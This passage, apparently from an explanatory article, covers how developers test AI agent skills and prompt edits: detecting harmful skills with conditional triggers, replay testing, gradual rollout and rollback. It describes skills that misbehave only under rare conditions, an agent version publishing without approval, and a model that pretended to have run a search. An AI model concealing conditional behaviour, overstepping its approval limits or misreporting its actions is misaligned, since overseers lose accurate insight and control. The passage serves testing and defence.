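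Running a skill on ordinary tasks rarely triggers a behavior that depends on an unusual condition. When Li and colleagues both read skills' contents and ran them, they detected 95% to 99.5% of harmful skills on three benchmarks and wrongly flagged 2% to 4% of clean ones on the two benchmarks that included any. Running the skills without first reading them detected only 2% to 8% of the harmful ones. Reading without running detected 78% to 84%, with more false alarms. The figures for the partial methods seem to come from small samples, but the gap is far too large to be chance.

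SkillSentry compares a skill with no skill, but the four runs would also work for two versions. The developer runs both versions with and without the condition *C* and computes

$$\big[f(\text{new},C)-f(\text{old},C)\big]-\big[f(\text{new},\text{no }C)-f(\text{old},\text{no }C)\big]$$

where *f* is the rate of some behavior. Suppose *C* is permission to publish, and the old version never publishes without approval. If the new version does so in 6 of 10 runs with the permission and in none without it, the result is 60 percentage points, and an ordinary test account would have shown no difference.

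The main limitation is that a person or model has to guess the condition first. A skill's text can't show which other skills a user has installed or what notes an agent has saved. SkillSentry also took about two minutes and 190,000 input tokens per skill in one test, which is reasonable before installing a stranger's skill but a lot to repeat for every small edit.

### Fresh inputs, gradual release and rollback

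A developer can replace some of the inputs before each review. Ten reviews with 200 new requests each cover 2,000 requests, instead of the 200 covered by reusing the same suite. But if last month's edit introduced a fault, this month's old and new versions both have it, and comparing them won't show it. Running an earlier trusted version on the new inputs as well helps reveal such faults.

Replaying logged conversations is a good way to get new inputs, but Williams and colleagues report some large errors in their estimates. They underestimated by a factor of 21 how often the model misbehaved by using a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Most of their largest errors came from differences between the replay and the real product, and tools that depend on outside data are especially hard to reproduce. A replay can also be too small to include rare failures. A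 failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million.

Some conditions appear only in real use, so a cautious team releases an edit to a small share of users first. If a product handles 50,000 requests a day and 1% of them go to the new version, that version has a 95% chance of meeting a 1-in-1,000 condition at least once within about six days. The team should assign whole users to a version rather than single requests, because memory carries over between requests and later turns depend on earlier ones. It should also keep a random group on the old version during the same days for comparison.

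Gradual release only helps if someone notices the problem. Anthropic began investigating complaints about Claude Code in early March 2026 but at first found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Its three changes reached different users at different times, and together they looked like a vague general decline. Two unrelated experiments also made the idle-session bug hard to reproduce internally. Anthropic now plans gradual rollouts and a waiting period for changes that might make the agent less capable. Monitoring specific events, such as deleted files or messages sent without approval, should reveal problems faster than waiting for complaints.

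Restoring the old prompt limits the damage. Anthropic, for example, withdrew its 25-word limit four days after release. But a rollback doesn't bring back deleted emails or retract published notes, and the agent will still read anything it saved to memory under the new version.
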